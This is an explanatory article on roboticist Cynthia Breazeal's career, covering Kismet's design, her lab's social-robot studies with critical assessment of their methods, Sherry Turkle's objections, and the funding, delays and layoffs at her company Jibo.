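# Cynthia Breazeal: Her Career in Social Robotics and AI Education

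## How did Breazeal come to robotics, and what did she build as a student?

Cynthia Breazeal is an American roboticist and a professor at the Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As a doctoral student in the late 1990s, she built Kismet, a robot head that responded to people with facial expressions, movements and babble. She later co-founded Jibo, a company that sold a home robot, and became director of RAISE, MIT's initiative on AI education.

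A social robot is designed to interact with people through human signals such as gaze, facial expression, speech and gesture. The broader field of human-robot interaction studies how people and robots communicate and work together, and it includes machines that don't use these signals, such as remote-controlled bomb-disposal vehicles. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) described the older ideal that social robots departed from, which was that an autonomous robot should work as independently of people as possible, often far away from them, on tasks such as sweeping minefields or exploring other planets.

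### From Santa Barbara to a six-legged robot

Breazeal was born in Albuquerque in 1967 to two computer scientists who worked at national laboratories. In the acknowledgements of her dissertation, *Sociable Machines* (2000), she recalled seeing *Star Wars* as a girl and hearing her classmates argue over whether its two droids were real, citing the wires in C3PO's abdomen as evidence. She earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1989, and then joined Rodney Brooks's group at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

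Brooks had made his name by attacking the standard way of controlling a mobile robot. In the standard design, sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to work out a sequence of actions, and a last module carried out the plan. The robot couldn't act until the whole chain had run, by which time the world might have changed. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), Brooks instead divided control into layers that each connect sensing to acting. The lowest layer avoids objects. Layers above it wander, explore and build maps, and the top layer reasons about how objects behave. In this approach, called behavior-based robotics, a robot's behavior arises from many simple sensing-and-acting routines rather than from one central plan.

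Breazeal's first robot in the group, Hannibal, was an extreme case of the method. It succeeded an earlier six-legged walker, Genghis, and was the subject of her 1993 master's thesis, *Robust agent control of an autonomous robot with many sensors and actuators* (Ferrell, 1993). She wrote the thesis under the name Cynthia Ferrell, which also appears on her early papers. Hannibal weighed about six pounds and carried eight computers and more than 100 sensors. To make it walk, she spread the control over roughly 1,500 small processes, all running at once. A NASA fellowship, administered through the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, helped fund her work.

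Breazeal then earned a Doctor of Science (ScD) in 2000, with Brooks as her advisor. The dissertation's title page and MIT's library record for Breazeal (2000) both give that degree, as does MIT News' *Cynthia Breazeal named Media Lab associate director* (2020). *Rodney Brooks Bio* lists two Kismet videos from her "PhD defense", but MIT's engineering departments treat the two degrees as equivalent.

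### Cog, Mars and the idea for Kismet

Brooks assigned Breazeal to work on Cog, a humanoid robot with a torso, arms and a head but no legs, for her doctorate. The group built Cog to test whether the behavior-based approach could be extended from insect-like robots toward humanlike ones. They suspected that humanlike intelligence depends on having a humanlike body and using it among people and objects, so they set out to build such a body and see what could develop in it. Breazeal was one of several graduate students who built the robot, and she is the second of five authors on the group's 1999 account of the project.

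Her most useful result with Cog came from a fault one day, when the group ran the robot's arm control and vision system at the same time with no connection between them. The arm kept reaching and grasping at nothing, while the eyes and head turned toward whatever moved. When Breazeal wiggled an eraser on the table, Cog looked at it, reached, and missed. To an onlooker, the robot seemed to be trying to pick up the eraser with her help. Breazeal concluded that social interaction with a robot was "lower hanging fruit" than she had thought. But Cog was too big and intimidating for this purpose, and she wanted a robot she could treat as a very young child.

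Breazeal gave another account in *How to build robots that can live alongside us*, a Masters of Scale interview on the podcast *Pioneers of AI*. There she dated her change of direction to 1997, when NASA landed the Sojourner rover on Mars. During the celebration, she realized that robots had gone into oceans and volcanoes and now to another planet, and she asked, "Why are they not in our homes?" She had been close to that kind of work herself, since a Jet Propulsion Laboratory fellowship had supported her walking robot. The date also fits her statement in May 2000 that the work on Kismet had taken three years. The two accounts are compatible, because the Mars landing explains why she thought the work was worth doing and the eraser game explains how she thought it could be done.

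### How Kismet worked

Breazeal modeled Kismet's interactions with people on those between a baby and its caregiver. Adults talk to babies as if babies already understood, and developmental psychologists think this is partly how babies learn to communicate. Breazeal gave Kismet a babylike face so that people would talk to it the same way. The head was about one and a half times the size of an adult's and had 21 independently controlled movements: three for the eyes, three for the neck and 15 for the ears, eyebrows, eyelids, lips and other features.

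The robot used two wide-angle cameras between its eyes to find people and toys and estimate their distance. A camera behind each pupil gave a narrower, sharper view for tasks such as finding a person's eyes. The visitor wore a small microphone to pick up speech. Fifteen networked computers ran the system.

Kismet's attention software scored the wide-angle image for motion, bright color and skin tone, added the scores into a single map, and turned the robot's eyes toward the highest-scoring point. The weights changed with the robot's internal state, so skin tone counted more when the software was seeking a person and bright color counted more when it was seeking a toy. A target's score also faded with time, which kept the gaze from staying on one thing.

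The robot's drives were three counters representing needs for contact with people, stimulation by toys, and rest. Each counter drifted upward when nothing satisfied the need. Each had a comfortable middle range between under-stimulation and overload, so a person who came too close or moved too fast was as much of a problem as no person at all.

*Emotional state.* Breazeal was careful to say that "emotion" here meant a set of computational processes, named by analogy with animals and humans. When the software detected a significant condition, such as praise, a missing toy or a threat, it attached three numbers to it, each between −1250 and +1250. Arousal measured how stirring the event was, valence how good or bad, and stance whether to approach or withdraw. Nine processes (joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm) then competed, and the one with the highest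 activation won. The activation of each was

*A* = *E* + *B* + *P* − δ*t*

where *E* is how well the incoming numbers fit that emotion, *B* is a fixed offset that makes some emotions easier to set off, *P* is a bonus for the emotion already active, so that the face doesn't flicker between states, and δ*t* is a decay that brings the activation back down within seconds.

An earlier version averaged all the incoming numbers. If the robot was "tired" (low arousal) and someone thrust a toy at it (high arousal), the two canceled out and Kismet did not react. Breazeal fixed this by filtering the inputs separately for each emotion before averaging them.

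Kismet's drives and the winning emotion both added activation to particular behaviors, such as searching, approaching, playing or escaping. With a friendly person in front of it, Kismet was usually in a "content" or "interested" state, and the behavior system determined what it did. A strong emotion could briefly take over.

The same three numbers, for arousal, valence and stance, also set the robot's facial expression. Breazeal designed nine basic poses and placed them at different points in the space defined by those numbers. The software blended the poses according to where the current state lay in that space, which allowed in-between faces such as a sly grin. A speech synthesizer produced babble whose sound varied with the emotional state.

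Suppose a visitor leans in and shakes a toy in front of Kismet's eyes. The cameras detect something large, close and fast, a combination the software treats as a threat and tags with an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000. Sorrow fits the negative valence and surprise fits the high arousal, but only fear fits all three values, so the software selects fear. When fear's activation reaches a lower threshold, the face turns fearful and the head shrinks back. If the toy keeps coming and the activation passes a higher threshold, Kismet closes its eyes and turns away. The gap between the thresholds gives the visitor time to see the expression and stop, and Breazeal reported that people typically did back off. A face that came too close overloaded Kismet's drive for human contact and led to a similar withdrawal. Breazeal (2002) noted in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot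 Interaction* that the robot's expressions also drew people to a distance at which its limited vision worked better.

### What the experiments found

Breazeal tested whether strangers could read Kismet's face by showing 17 people, 12 of them twelve-year-olds, color pictures of seven expressions. They chose a label for each from a list of ten. A second group of seven people, six of them children, watched video clips in which Kismet used its posture as well as its face, and chose from seven labels.

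| Expression | Correct, still pictures (17 people; chance 10%) | Correct, video (7 people; chance 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83% | 86% |
| Joy | 82% | 57% |
| Surprise | 82% | 71% |
| Anger | 77% | 86% |
| Disgust | 71% | 86% |
| Stern | 54% | not shown |
| Fear | 47% | 86% |
| Interest | not shown | 71% |

People did far better than guessing. Fear was hard to recognize in the pictures, and Breazeal attributed some of the errors to the lips, which curved up slightly at the ends where they met the motors, so some people saw joy. The average score rose from 70.9 percent with pictures to 77.6 percent with video, and she concluded that movement makes expressions easier to recognize. That inference is shaky because the video group had fewer labels to choose from and never saw the stern face, which had been one of the two hardest. Also, with seven people, a single answer changes the score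 for an expression by 14 points.

Across several languages, parents use similar melodies to praise, forbid, soothe and call a baby's attention. Breazeal and her fellow student Lijin Aryananda trained a classifier to distinguish these four tones and neutral speech using only pitch and loudness. They trained it on 726 recordings of two women who often worked with Kismet. On 371 further utterances from the same women, it was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. Breazeal reported 97.5 percent accuracy for prohibitions.

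Newcomers' speech was harder to classify. For *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) had five women speak to Kismet in English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian, and collected 266 utterances. The classifier recognized 20 of 23 strongly voiced prohibitions but only 12 of 36 medium ones. It did badly on bids for attention, partly because people say "Kismet" with a rise and fall in pitch that resembles praise. Their counts come to about 52 percent correct over all 266 utterances. The errors were fairly harmless, since the system did not mistake strong praise for strong scolding or the reverse.

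The women made up for much of this themselves. When Kismet showed the wrong expression, they repeated the message with more exaggeration until it showed the right one. One scolded it in a lower and lower voice until it frowned. Several said they felt "terrible" or "guilty" afterwards. This sort of emotional pull troubled the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle when she watched children with Kismet.

The turn-taking experiment tested whether people could keep a conversational rhythm with a robot that babbled. Four people aged 12 to 28, all new to Kismet, had a "play" conversation with it, knowing that it neither spoke nor understood English. Kismet needed a pause of at least half a second before taking its turn, about twice as long as an adult needs, so it used visible cues to manage the delay. It looked aside to keep its turn, and raised its brows or leaned forward to give it up. Averaged over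 the four people, 82.5 percent of turns passed smoothly, 10.9 percent were interruptions and 6.3 percent were awkward pauses.

The exchanges also got smoother. One participant's longest early run without a breakdown lasted 21 seconds, and a later one lasted 70. Breazeal credited the cues, saying that people learned to wait for Kismet's raised brows and used shorter phrases. She may well be right, but the sessions lasted only about two to six minutes, and there was no comparison session without the cues, so people might have adjusted to any slow partner.

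### What Kismet could not do

Kismet classified speech by how a person spoke and did not understand the words, so a compliment in a stern voice would register as a scolding. The classifier was tuned to women willing to use baby talk. Kismet was also slow, taking about half a second to classify an utterance and another one to two seconds to react.

Kismet's larger shortcoming was in learning. Breazeal had wanted a robot that she could teach through play, but Discover noted in 1998 that Kismet wasn't really learning yet. In her dissertation two years later, she provided what she called the infrastructure for social learning and left the learning itself to future work. She stayed at the AI Laboratory as a postdoctoral associate leading the Kismet team, and told MIT News that the goal was still a machine that "learns things as we learn them, through social interactions". In the 2003 paper, learning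 was still a next step, as was any ability to reason about what another person was feeling.

### *Designing Sociable Robots*

Breazeal described the project in full in *Designing Sociable Robots*, which MIT Press published in 2002. Some biographies say 2004, which is probably the date of a paperback, since she was already citing it as a 2002 book in her own papers.

In her dissertation, Breazeal based her case for such robots on experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass with ordinary computers. They found that people are polite to computers, avoid criticizing them and like being flattered by them, though the same people strongly deny doing any of this. Reeves and Nass concluded that a social interface might suit everyone. Breazeal extended the idea to robots, a step she called a working assumption. She argued that if a robot uses human signals, people need no training to work with it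 and can teach it as they would teach a person, by directing its attention, showing it what to do and giving it feedback through their faces and voices. Designers should therefore judge the person and the robot as one system. The Kismet studies support her claim about interaction reasonably well but did not test her claim about teaching.

Breazeal's own papers show that others were building expressive robots before she finished her doctorate, which makes two accounts of her role hard to accept as they stand. MIT News, her university's news service, calls the book "pivotal in launching the field", and Breazeal said in the Masters of Scale interview that Kismet is recognized as the world's first social robot and that nobody else had really been working on the problem. But by 1997 Fumio Hara and Hiroshi Kobayashi in Tokyo had a face robot with silicone skin, teeth and hair that could recognize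 six human expressions and mimic them. A group at Waseda University had a cartoonlike head that narrowed its eyes at bright light and looked annoyed when someone blew smoke at it. Museums were also trying out guide robots with expressive faces before she finished her doctorate, and her acknowledgements thank Kerstin Dautenhahn, another researcher, for sharing "the same dream" of socially intelligent robots.

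In the interview, Breazeal said that Japanese humanoid builders of the 1990s were concentrating on physical skills such as walking and opening doors. That is a fair description of Honda's walking robots, but it overlooks the Japanese face robots. She made a better case for Kismet in her 2002 paper, arguing that the Japanese face projects had focused on mechanical design, vision and control, whereas she studied what happened when an untrained person and a robot responded to each other continuously. Kismet joined perception, internal state and expression in one loop that ran fast enough for strangers to play with it, and Breazeal then measured what they did. The book has a good claim to have given scattered projects a shared problem and a worked example of how to study it, though "first social robot" is too strong a description of Kismet.

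## What has her research group built and found?

Breazeal joined the Media Lab faculty in the early 2000s and started a research group called Robotic Life. It had been renamed the Personal Robots Group by 2008, when Kidd and Breazeal listed that affiliation in *Robots at Home* (2008). Graduate students led much of the work, with Breazeal as their advisor. The robots became mechanically simpler, from about 60 motors in Leonardo to five basic movements in Tega. The group first studied what a robot could learn about a person and later studied whether robots could benefit people.

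### Leonardo and Nexi

Kismet could hold a person's attention but couldn't learn from them. Breazeal's next robot, Leonardo, was meant to learn from people. It was furry, stood about two and a half feet tall, and resembled no real animal. Stan Winston Studio, a Hollywood effects company, completed its body in 2002. The graduate students on the project included Matt Berlin, Andrew Brooks, Jesse Gray, Guy Hoffman and Andrea Thomaz.

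One line of work drew on what the group called spatial scaffolding, the way people teach by moving objects. Someone helping a child with a puzzle, for example, will often push the useful pieces closer and take the wrong ones away. In a test task, a teacher wanted Leonardo to build a sailboat using only red and blue virtual blocks. When the robot went for a green block, the teacher pulled the block away and moved red and blue ones toward the robot. Leonardo used these movements to identify the right colors.

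The group also designed Leonardo to track what a person believes, even when the belief is wrong. Suppose a man knows that one locked box holds cookies and another holds crackers. Someone secretly swaps the contents, and he tries to open the box where he thinks the cookies are. Leonardo's software modeled what the man knew separately from what the robot knew. Leonardo could therefore infer that he wanted cookies and open a box that contained some, rather than help him open the one that now held crackers. The method came from simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position.

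In 2008, the group presented Nexi, which added mobility and hands. The group called this type of robot MDS, for mobile, dexterous and social, and built it to study teamwork between people and robots that can move around, handle objects and signal with their faces.

### Autom, the diet coach

Cory Kidd, one of Breazeal's doctoral students, wanted social robots to be used outside the laboratory. In a 2005 paper, *Sociable Robot Systems for Real-World Problems*, he and Breazeal proposed a robot for people trying to keep off weight they had lost. This proposal led to Autom, the subject of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Designing for long-term human-robot interaction and application to weight loss*.

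Autom sat on a counter and had a moving head and eyes, a camera for finding the user's face, and a touchscreen. Once or twice a day, the user spent about five minutes recording food and exercise with it. Autom spoke each line, looked down at the screen when it was the user's turn to answer, and gave advice.

To keep people from getting bored, Kidd and Breazeal had the software vary the conversation with the time of day, the user's recent entries and an estimate of how the relationship was going. To make that estimate, Autom asked two questions a day from a short questionnaire that therapists use to measure trust and shared purpose with a patient, and each answer was scored from 0 to 600. From the ninth day, the software subtracted the average for the previous four days from the average for the latest four. If the result was below −25, Autom switched to "repair" dialogue, in which it talked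 about the relationship itself. This rule seems reversed, because Kidd and Breazeal also write that 0 meant "strongly agree", so a falling score would mean growing trust. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

The trial took place around Boston in the summer and fall of 2007, according to Ars Electronica's *Autom*. Kidd and Breazeal recruited 45 people who wanted to lose weight, 36 of them women, with an average age of 50. A third took home the robot, a third took home a computer with the same software and touchscreen, and a third took home a paper log based on one from Boston Medical Center. They agreed to take part for four weeks and could then continue for two more.

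People used the robot for an average of 50.6 days, compared with 36.2 for the computer and 26.7 for the paper log. Some kept using the robot after the study period ended. Robot users lasted nearly twice as long as people with the paper log and 1.4 times as long as those with the computer, although the paper's abstract gives "nearly twice" as the figure for "the other methods" in general. Robot users also felt a closer alliance with their system than computer users did, scoring 68 against 234 on a questionnaire where a lower number meant stronger agreement.

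The people who used the robot did not lose more weight than the others. The average loss was 2.2 percent of body weight with the robot, 2.0 percent with the computer and 2.4 percent with paper. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this, because anyone who joins a diet study tends to lose some weight and the benefit of sticking with a log takes much longer to appear. That is reasonable, but it means the study did not test their claim that the robot shows promise for keeping weight off.

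The trial's main weakness is that the computer was silent and had no eyes, so the design can't show whether the robot did better because of its body, its voice, its gaze or all three. The statistics also imply that the main analysis covered only 33 of the 45 people, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 12. This matters because the study measured how long people stick with something, so any who dropped out are part of the result. The daily trust questions are also a problem because people answered them on the same machine they were rating, and Reeves and Nass had found that people are polite to computers. A longer questionnaire, completed on paper at the end, also favored the robot, so politeness is less likely to explain the whole difference.

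### MeBot and Huggable

With MeBot, which Sigurdur Adalgeirsson developed as a student in the group, the researchers also studied whether a body helps when the social partner is a real person somewhere else. The robot displayed a caller's face on a small screen and had a neck and arms that moved with the caller's gestures. People felt more involved with callers and more willing to cooperate when the callers could gesture through the robot than when their faces appeared on a screen that didn't move.

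Huggable, a robotic teddy bear that the group first prototyped in 2006, also relied on a human operator when it was used in a hospital. Child life specialists are hospital staff who use play to help children cope with pain, boredom and fear, and there are too few of them to be with every child. The group wanted to know whether a robot could help them support more children. Sooyeon Jeong, a doctoral student, worked on the project with Deirdre Logan and Peter Weinstock of Boston Children's Hospital.

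Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues (2017), in *Huggable*, randomly assigned 54 patients aged 3 to 10 to a single session with either the robot bear, a tablet showing an animated version of it, or a plush bear. NEJM Journal Watch gives the group sizes as 18, 17 and 19. A specialist sat at the bedside in every session. For the robot and the tablet, another specialist outside the room watched through a camera, triggered the bear's movements and spoke for it, using software that raised their voice to sound childlike. The specialist at the bedside puppeteered the plush bear. Each child could play for as long as they liked, and sessions lasted about 30 minutes on average.

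Children played longest with the robot and least with the plush bear, with the tablet in between. The number of remarks from the children and from relatives in the room followed the same order. This is better evidence for the robot's advantage over the plush bear than over the tablet. The main analysis coded the robot, tablet and plush bear as −1, 0 and 1 and tested for a straight-line trend. When groups are similar in size, the result depends almost entirely on the difference between the robot and the plush bear, and the paper reports no direct comparison of robot and tablet for playing time or talk. The analysis also counted remarks per session rather than per minute, and children who play longer have more time to talk.

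Jeong and colleagues also measured how much the children moved. A person watching the videos pushed a joystick to rate movement from 0 (none) to 1 (active). They left 17 children out of the analysis because they were too tired to move much.

| Average movement | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.070 | 0.095 | 0.237 |
| Tablet character | 0.147 | 0.181 | 0.193 |
| Plush bear | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.177 |

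Only the robot group became clearly more active during the session. But it started at less than half the level of the other two groups, and its lead at the end was small compared with the variation between children. Some of the rise could have come from shy or wary children warming up to the robot.

The three specialists who took part saw no critical difference between the robot and the tablet in how well they engaged children. For the most exhausted patients, the specialists preferred the plush bear because the other two demanded more of a child.

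*Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan, Breazeal and colleagues, 2019) reports that children in the same trial who met the robot had more positive feelings than those who got the plush bear. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, 93 percent of the children who met the robot called it fun, compared with 75 percent for the plush bear, and answers for the tablet were similar to those for the robot. The groups did not differ significantly in skin conductance or other possible signs of stress recorded by wristbands. The researchers excluded five of the 18 children in the robot group from the wristband analysis because of technical faults, trouble with the wristbands or fear of the robot, and leaving out frightened children is likely to make the robot look better.

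The biggest weakness of the Huggable trial is that the children were talking to a trained human who spoke through the robot bear. Medical journalist Lisa Rapaport quoted Emond, an outside researcher, who pointed out that some outcomes improved in all three groups and that the trial couldn't establish whether the robot was better than an ordinary visit.

### Tega and early language learning

Unlike the hospital version of Huggable, Tega ran on its own. It is about the size of a teddy bear, with red fur, blue stripes and a phone for a face, and it can lean, twist, squash and stretch. Jacqueline Kory Westlund, Samuel Spaulding, Goren Gordon and Hae Won Park led studies with it. The group wanted to know whether a robot that behaved like another child, rather than a teacher, could help young children learn language.

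Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues took Tega into three preschool classrooms for two months (*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, 2016). There, 34 children aged 3 to 5 played up to seven sessions, each a few minutes long, of a tablet game about a trip to Spain. An animated toucan on the tablet taught the Spanish words, while Tega played along, gave hints and encouraged the child.

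For half of the children in the final analysis, Tega adjusted its encouragement to the individual. Software estimated two things from the child's face: valence, or how positive the expression was, on a scale from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. After each task, the robot chose one of seven responses, such as acting excited, yawning or doing nothing, and then received a reward of

*r* = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

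Tega started by mirroring the child's mood. It tried a random response 75 percent of the time in the first session and 25 percent by the third, and it gradually came to favor the responses that had earned high rewards with that child. With the other children, it kept its starting rules throughout.

Between the first and last sessions, the children's valence rose by 7 points with the adjusting robot and fell by 18 points with the fixed one. The robot's gestures had little effect on engagement, except that a yawn lowered it. The children learned some Spanish words, mostly the ones that came up most often.

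Gordon and colleagues based the comparison on just 18 children, nine in each group. They left out seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and another nine who were still learning English and hadn't followed the spoken directions. The same face-reading software supplied both the robot's reward and the study's main outcome, so the result shows that the robot learned to raise the score it was trained to raise. It is harder to say whether the children were happier. The study also had no group without a robot, and the toucan did the teaching, so we can learn little about Tega from the word gains.

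Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) dealt with some of these problems in a later study, *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, of 67 children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English. About once a week for three months, Tega told children picture-book stories, asked questions and invited them to tell the stories back. It chose books to suit each child in one group and followed a fixed program for another. A third group only took the tests. The researchers put 25 unfamiliar words, such as "donned" and "clamor", in four of the stories.

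Errors on those words fell from 74 to 51 percent with the personalizing robot, from 75 to 61 percent with the fixed one, and from 79 to 75 percent with no robot. Out of 25 words, children got roughly six more right with the personalizing robot, three or four more with the fixed one, and one more with no robot. The advantage of personalizing was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and this is the group's best evidence that a robot's behavior affected learning. The gap between the robot groups and the no-robot group is weaker evidence, because children who never heard the stories had little chance to learn the words. Park and colleagues noted that their results resembled those of a 2010 study by M. F. Collins in which a person read to children. In that study, children who heard explanations of the new words ended with 53 percent errors, and those who didn't ended with 68 percent.

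### How much does the body matter?

Breazeal's group has often argued for embodiment, the idea that a robot's physical body gives it an advantage over a voice or a character on a screen. The trials support a more general claim, that people stay with a lively, responsive character longer than with a passive object or a form to fill in. Only the Huggable trial compared the same character as a robot and on a tablet, and the tablet version came close to the robot on several measures. Embodiment also has some support from earlier work by Daniel Leyzberg, Spaulding and Brian Scassellati, cited by Gordon and colleagues, suggesting that a physical tutor may be more effective than a virtual one.

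Another Tega experiment suggests that the robot's voice accounts for some of its effect on children. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (2017), Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues had the robot tell 45 children a story, using either a lively or a flat recording by the same actress. The robot's movements were the same in both versions. Children who heard the lively voice looked more attentive and borrowed more of the robot's story when they retold it. Of the 34 children who retold it again four to six weeks later, those who had heard the lively voice told longer versions.

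Novelty is harder to rule out, because a sick child who meets a robotic bear once, for half an hour, may be responding mainly to the surprise. Kevin Hommel, a psychologist at Cincinnati Children's Hospital who was not involved in the Huggable trial, asked whether children would stay interested or whether the robots would "lose their luster". Six weeks with Autom is a better test, but Kidd and Breazeal noted that people usually regain lost weight over months and years. Small groups are another problem, because a few unusual children can change the average in a group of nine, and a study that size can easily miss a real difference or a harm.

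### Turkle's objection and Breazeal's reply

In 2001, Turkle and Breazeal, with Scassellati and Olivia Dasté, introduced about 60 children to Kismet and Cog. Many of the children wanted the robots to like them. When Kismet failed to respond, some decided that it was ill or couldn't hear, and kept trying. Turkle came to see this as a danger, because a machine that makes eye contact and seems to need attention can lead a child to care about it even though it can't care back.

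Turkle now mainly criticizes chatbots. In her new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, she argues that they offer "pretend empathy" (Dizikes, 2026, *Who we become when we talk to machines*). She worries that people come to mistake this for real empathy and then turn away from friends and partners, who are more work and seem less understanding. At an MIT event on AI toys in October 2026, she said that AI is "de-skilling" children and that chatbots should stop using the first person (Daniel, 2026, *Children, AI, and chatbots*).

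A rule against the first person would cut out much of what Breazeal's robots say, though Turkle was not speaking about them on either occasion. Tega told children "My favorite color is blue" and "I like to dance!" Autom thanked dieters for coming back to talk. The group also studied how to strengthen people's bonds with robots. *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* describes an experiment that tested whether matching the robot's speech to the child's, or giving the robot a backstory, affected rapport and learning among 86 children aged 3 to 8.

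Breazeal replies that a robot should support the people around a child. "Our group designs technologies with the mindset that they're teammates," she said in MIT News' *Study: Social robots can benefit hospitalized children* (2019), adding that the group looks beyond the child and the robot to the specialists and parents. She and her colleagues held that Huggable should assist hospital staff and never replace them.

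The Huggable trial gives this reply some support, because relatives talked more when the robot was there, even though nobody had asked them to join in. That result may partly reflect the longer sessions, and the trial didn't measure family life after the robot had gone. The trial also can't answer Turkle, because a child life specialist in the hall was listening and choosing what the robot said. Turkle's objection applies to the version the researchers hope to build next, which would run by itself and might go home with the child. Logan has said that such robots could help meet children's emotional needs when caregivers and staff can't be there. At those times the robot would stand in for a person, which makes it hard to separate assisting people from replacing them.

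Tega and Autom already ran without a human operator, so they are closer to what Turkle has in mind. The trials measured words, facial expressions, days of use and feelings toward the machine, but not whether the children played less with their friends or the dieters relied less on their families, so they can't settle the disagreement.

The group has studied some of the risks itself. MIT Media Lab's *Cynthia Breazeal* lists a 2018 study by Randi Williams, Breazeal and others of children's conformity to a talking doll, and a 2022 study of children's views on advertising through social robots. The 2018 study's title includes the words "Voice-Enabled Toy Influences Children's Moral Decisions". Testing Breazeal's claim about human relationships requires studies that follow families over time, and the group later began such studies in homes with Jibo.

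## What was Jibo, and why did the company close?

Breazeal founded Jibo Inc. in 2012 to sell a social robot to families. Her group's earlier robots had each done one job, such as logging meals or practicing new words, for weeks or months at a time. She wanted Jibo to interest a whole household for years. The company raised nearly $73 million, sold the robot to the public for about a year, and closed in 2018.

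### What the robot did

Jibo sat on a counter or table and couldn't move around the house. It was about a foot tall, with a round head and a screen for a face. Three rotating joints, set at different angles at the base, middle and neck, let it lean, look up and down, and swivel to face someone. Former Disney animators worked on the movements, according to SlashGear's *Jibo Review*. One camera tracked and recognized people and another took photographs, while six microphones picked up speech and other sounds. Touch sensors under the plastic made it giggle or coo when someone stroked its head.

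People introduced themselves to Jibo by saying "Hey Jibo" six times and letting the camera learn their faces. The robot could recognize up to 15 people, according to The Robot Report's *Jibo social robot on sale for $899* (2017). It could greet them by name as they came into the room. It summarized the news, gave the weather, told jokes, answered trivia questions, took pictures and switched on lights through an outside web service. Much of the software ran on the company's servers, so the robot needed an internet connection.

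Jibo did many of the same things as a smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo, but it also moved, looked at people and sometimes started conversations. When both devices were in the room, SlashGear's reviewer tended to ask Jibo questions because it was more engaging. But at launch Jibo couldn't play requested music, make video calls or read e-books, while the Echo had thousands of add-on functions.

Jibo also did less than the company had led its first customers to expect. The crowdfunding page, *JIBO, The World's First Social Robot for the Home* (Breazeal, 2014), described video calls, voice messages, reminders and a store of apps from outside developers. The company said there that developers would get their software tools before the robots shipped, but the first robots shipped in September 2017, and the company then scheduled the full tools for 2018. It did warn on the page that some features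 in its promotional video might not be ready at launch.

### Funding and delays

Breazeal opened the campaign on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo on July 16, 2014, with a goal of $100,000. It closed on September 14 with $2,289,606 from 5,554 backers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Family Robot Jibo Finishes Indiegogo Run*. Later articles often give more than $3.6 million, which includes orders the company took after the campaign. Those orders brought the total on the Indiegogo page to $3,663,105 from 7,312 backers.

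Investors supplied far more. Some accounts describe about $70 million as a single "series A" round, the name for a startup's first large round of venture capital, but it was the total of several investments:

- Fortune (2014) reported $5.59 million in early funding from investors including Charles River Ventures.
- In January 2015, RRE Ventures led an investment of $25.3 million, as Xconomy's *“Social” Robot Maker Jibo Adds $25M, New CEO With Speech Chops* reported.
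- In August 2015, Acer, LG Uplus and other Asian companies added $11 million (Crowdfund Insider's *Jibo, Inc. Raises $11M in Series A Extension Financing*).
- A further $16 million brought the series A round to $52.3 million, according to Global Venturing's *Ningbo joins Jibo's series A family*.
- In November 2016, the company reported another $13.1 million to US regulators, as Crowe (2016) found in *Social Robot Maker Jibo Raises $13M*.

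These come to about $71 million, close to the "nearly $73 million" that later reports give.

The delivery date slipped repeatedly.

| Announced | Delivery plan |
|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | First robots in the 2015 holiday season, at $499 |
| After the campaign | New orders from April or May 2016, at $749 |
| April 2016 | October 2016 |
| August 2016 | No deliveries outside the US and Canada |
| September 2016 | November 2016, with unfinished software |
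| Later update | 2017 |

In April 2016, the company said it needed more time to improve the robot's skills and speech. According to The Robot Report, it cancelled orders from customers in 45 countries. The company blamed the robot's slow responses and said each country would eventually need a robot that spoke its language and used local servers. Indiegogo offered refunds to backers who were still waiting.

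By the time public sales opened in October 2017, the company had shipped more than 2,500 robots to backers. The robot now cost $899, 80 percent more than the price announced in 2014. Deliveries to the public began on November 7.

Breazeal was no longer chief executive by then. Startup Beat's *JIBO shatters crowdfunding goal for its robot with ‘heart’* called her "co-founder and CEO" in September 2014. In January 2015, Steve Chambers, a former executive at the speech-software company Nuance, took over as chief executive and she became chief scientist. He had been executive chairman since February 2014, according to Speech Technology's *Jibo Names New CEO, Raises $25 Million*. She was still chief scientist at the public launch, and MIT Media Lab's *An interview with Cynthia Breazeal* gives the same title in 2018. MIT's *Naturally Robotic*, which is undated, calls her chief experience officer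 but doesn't establish when she held that title. The company itself used both "founder" and "co-founder" for her.

### Reviews, layoffs and shutdown

Jibo received its best-known honor just as it reached the public, when Time's *The 25 Best Inventions of 2017* (2017) included it in an unranked list and the magazine put the robot on its cover. Time wrote that Jibo seemed "downright human" compared with earlier devices, but that its missing functions could make it a "tough sell" at $899.

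Other reviewers also had mixed opinions. SlashGear gave Jibo seven out of ten, praising its personality but complaining that there was often nothing useful to ask it to do. *Social robots arrive to praise, criticism* (Nelson, 2018) collected several more reviews. Wired's reviewer and his wife found the robot "absolutely adorable", while Molly Price at CNET thought it cost too much and did too little. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal called it "intriguing, creepy, and annoying—mostly annoying." The reviews support Breazeal's belief that an expressive body would appeal to people, but they are much weaker evidence that people would keep using the robot.

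The company began laying off staff in December 2017, a month after the first public deliveries, according to Speech Technology's *Layoffs at Jibo*. A much larger cut followed in June 2018. Xconomy's *Jibo Lays Off Staff Several Months After Launch of “Social Robot”* reported a former employee's account that a workforce of around 100 had shrunk to between five and ten people in Boston. The company said the cuts would give it more time to raise money or find a buyer.

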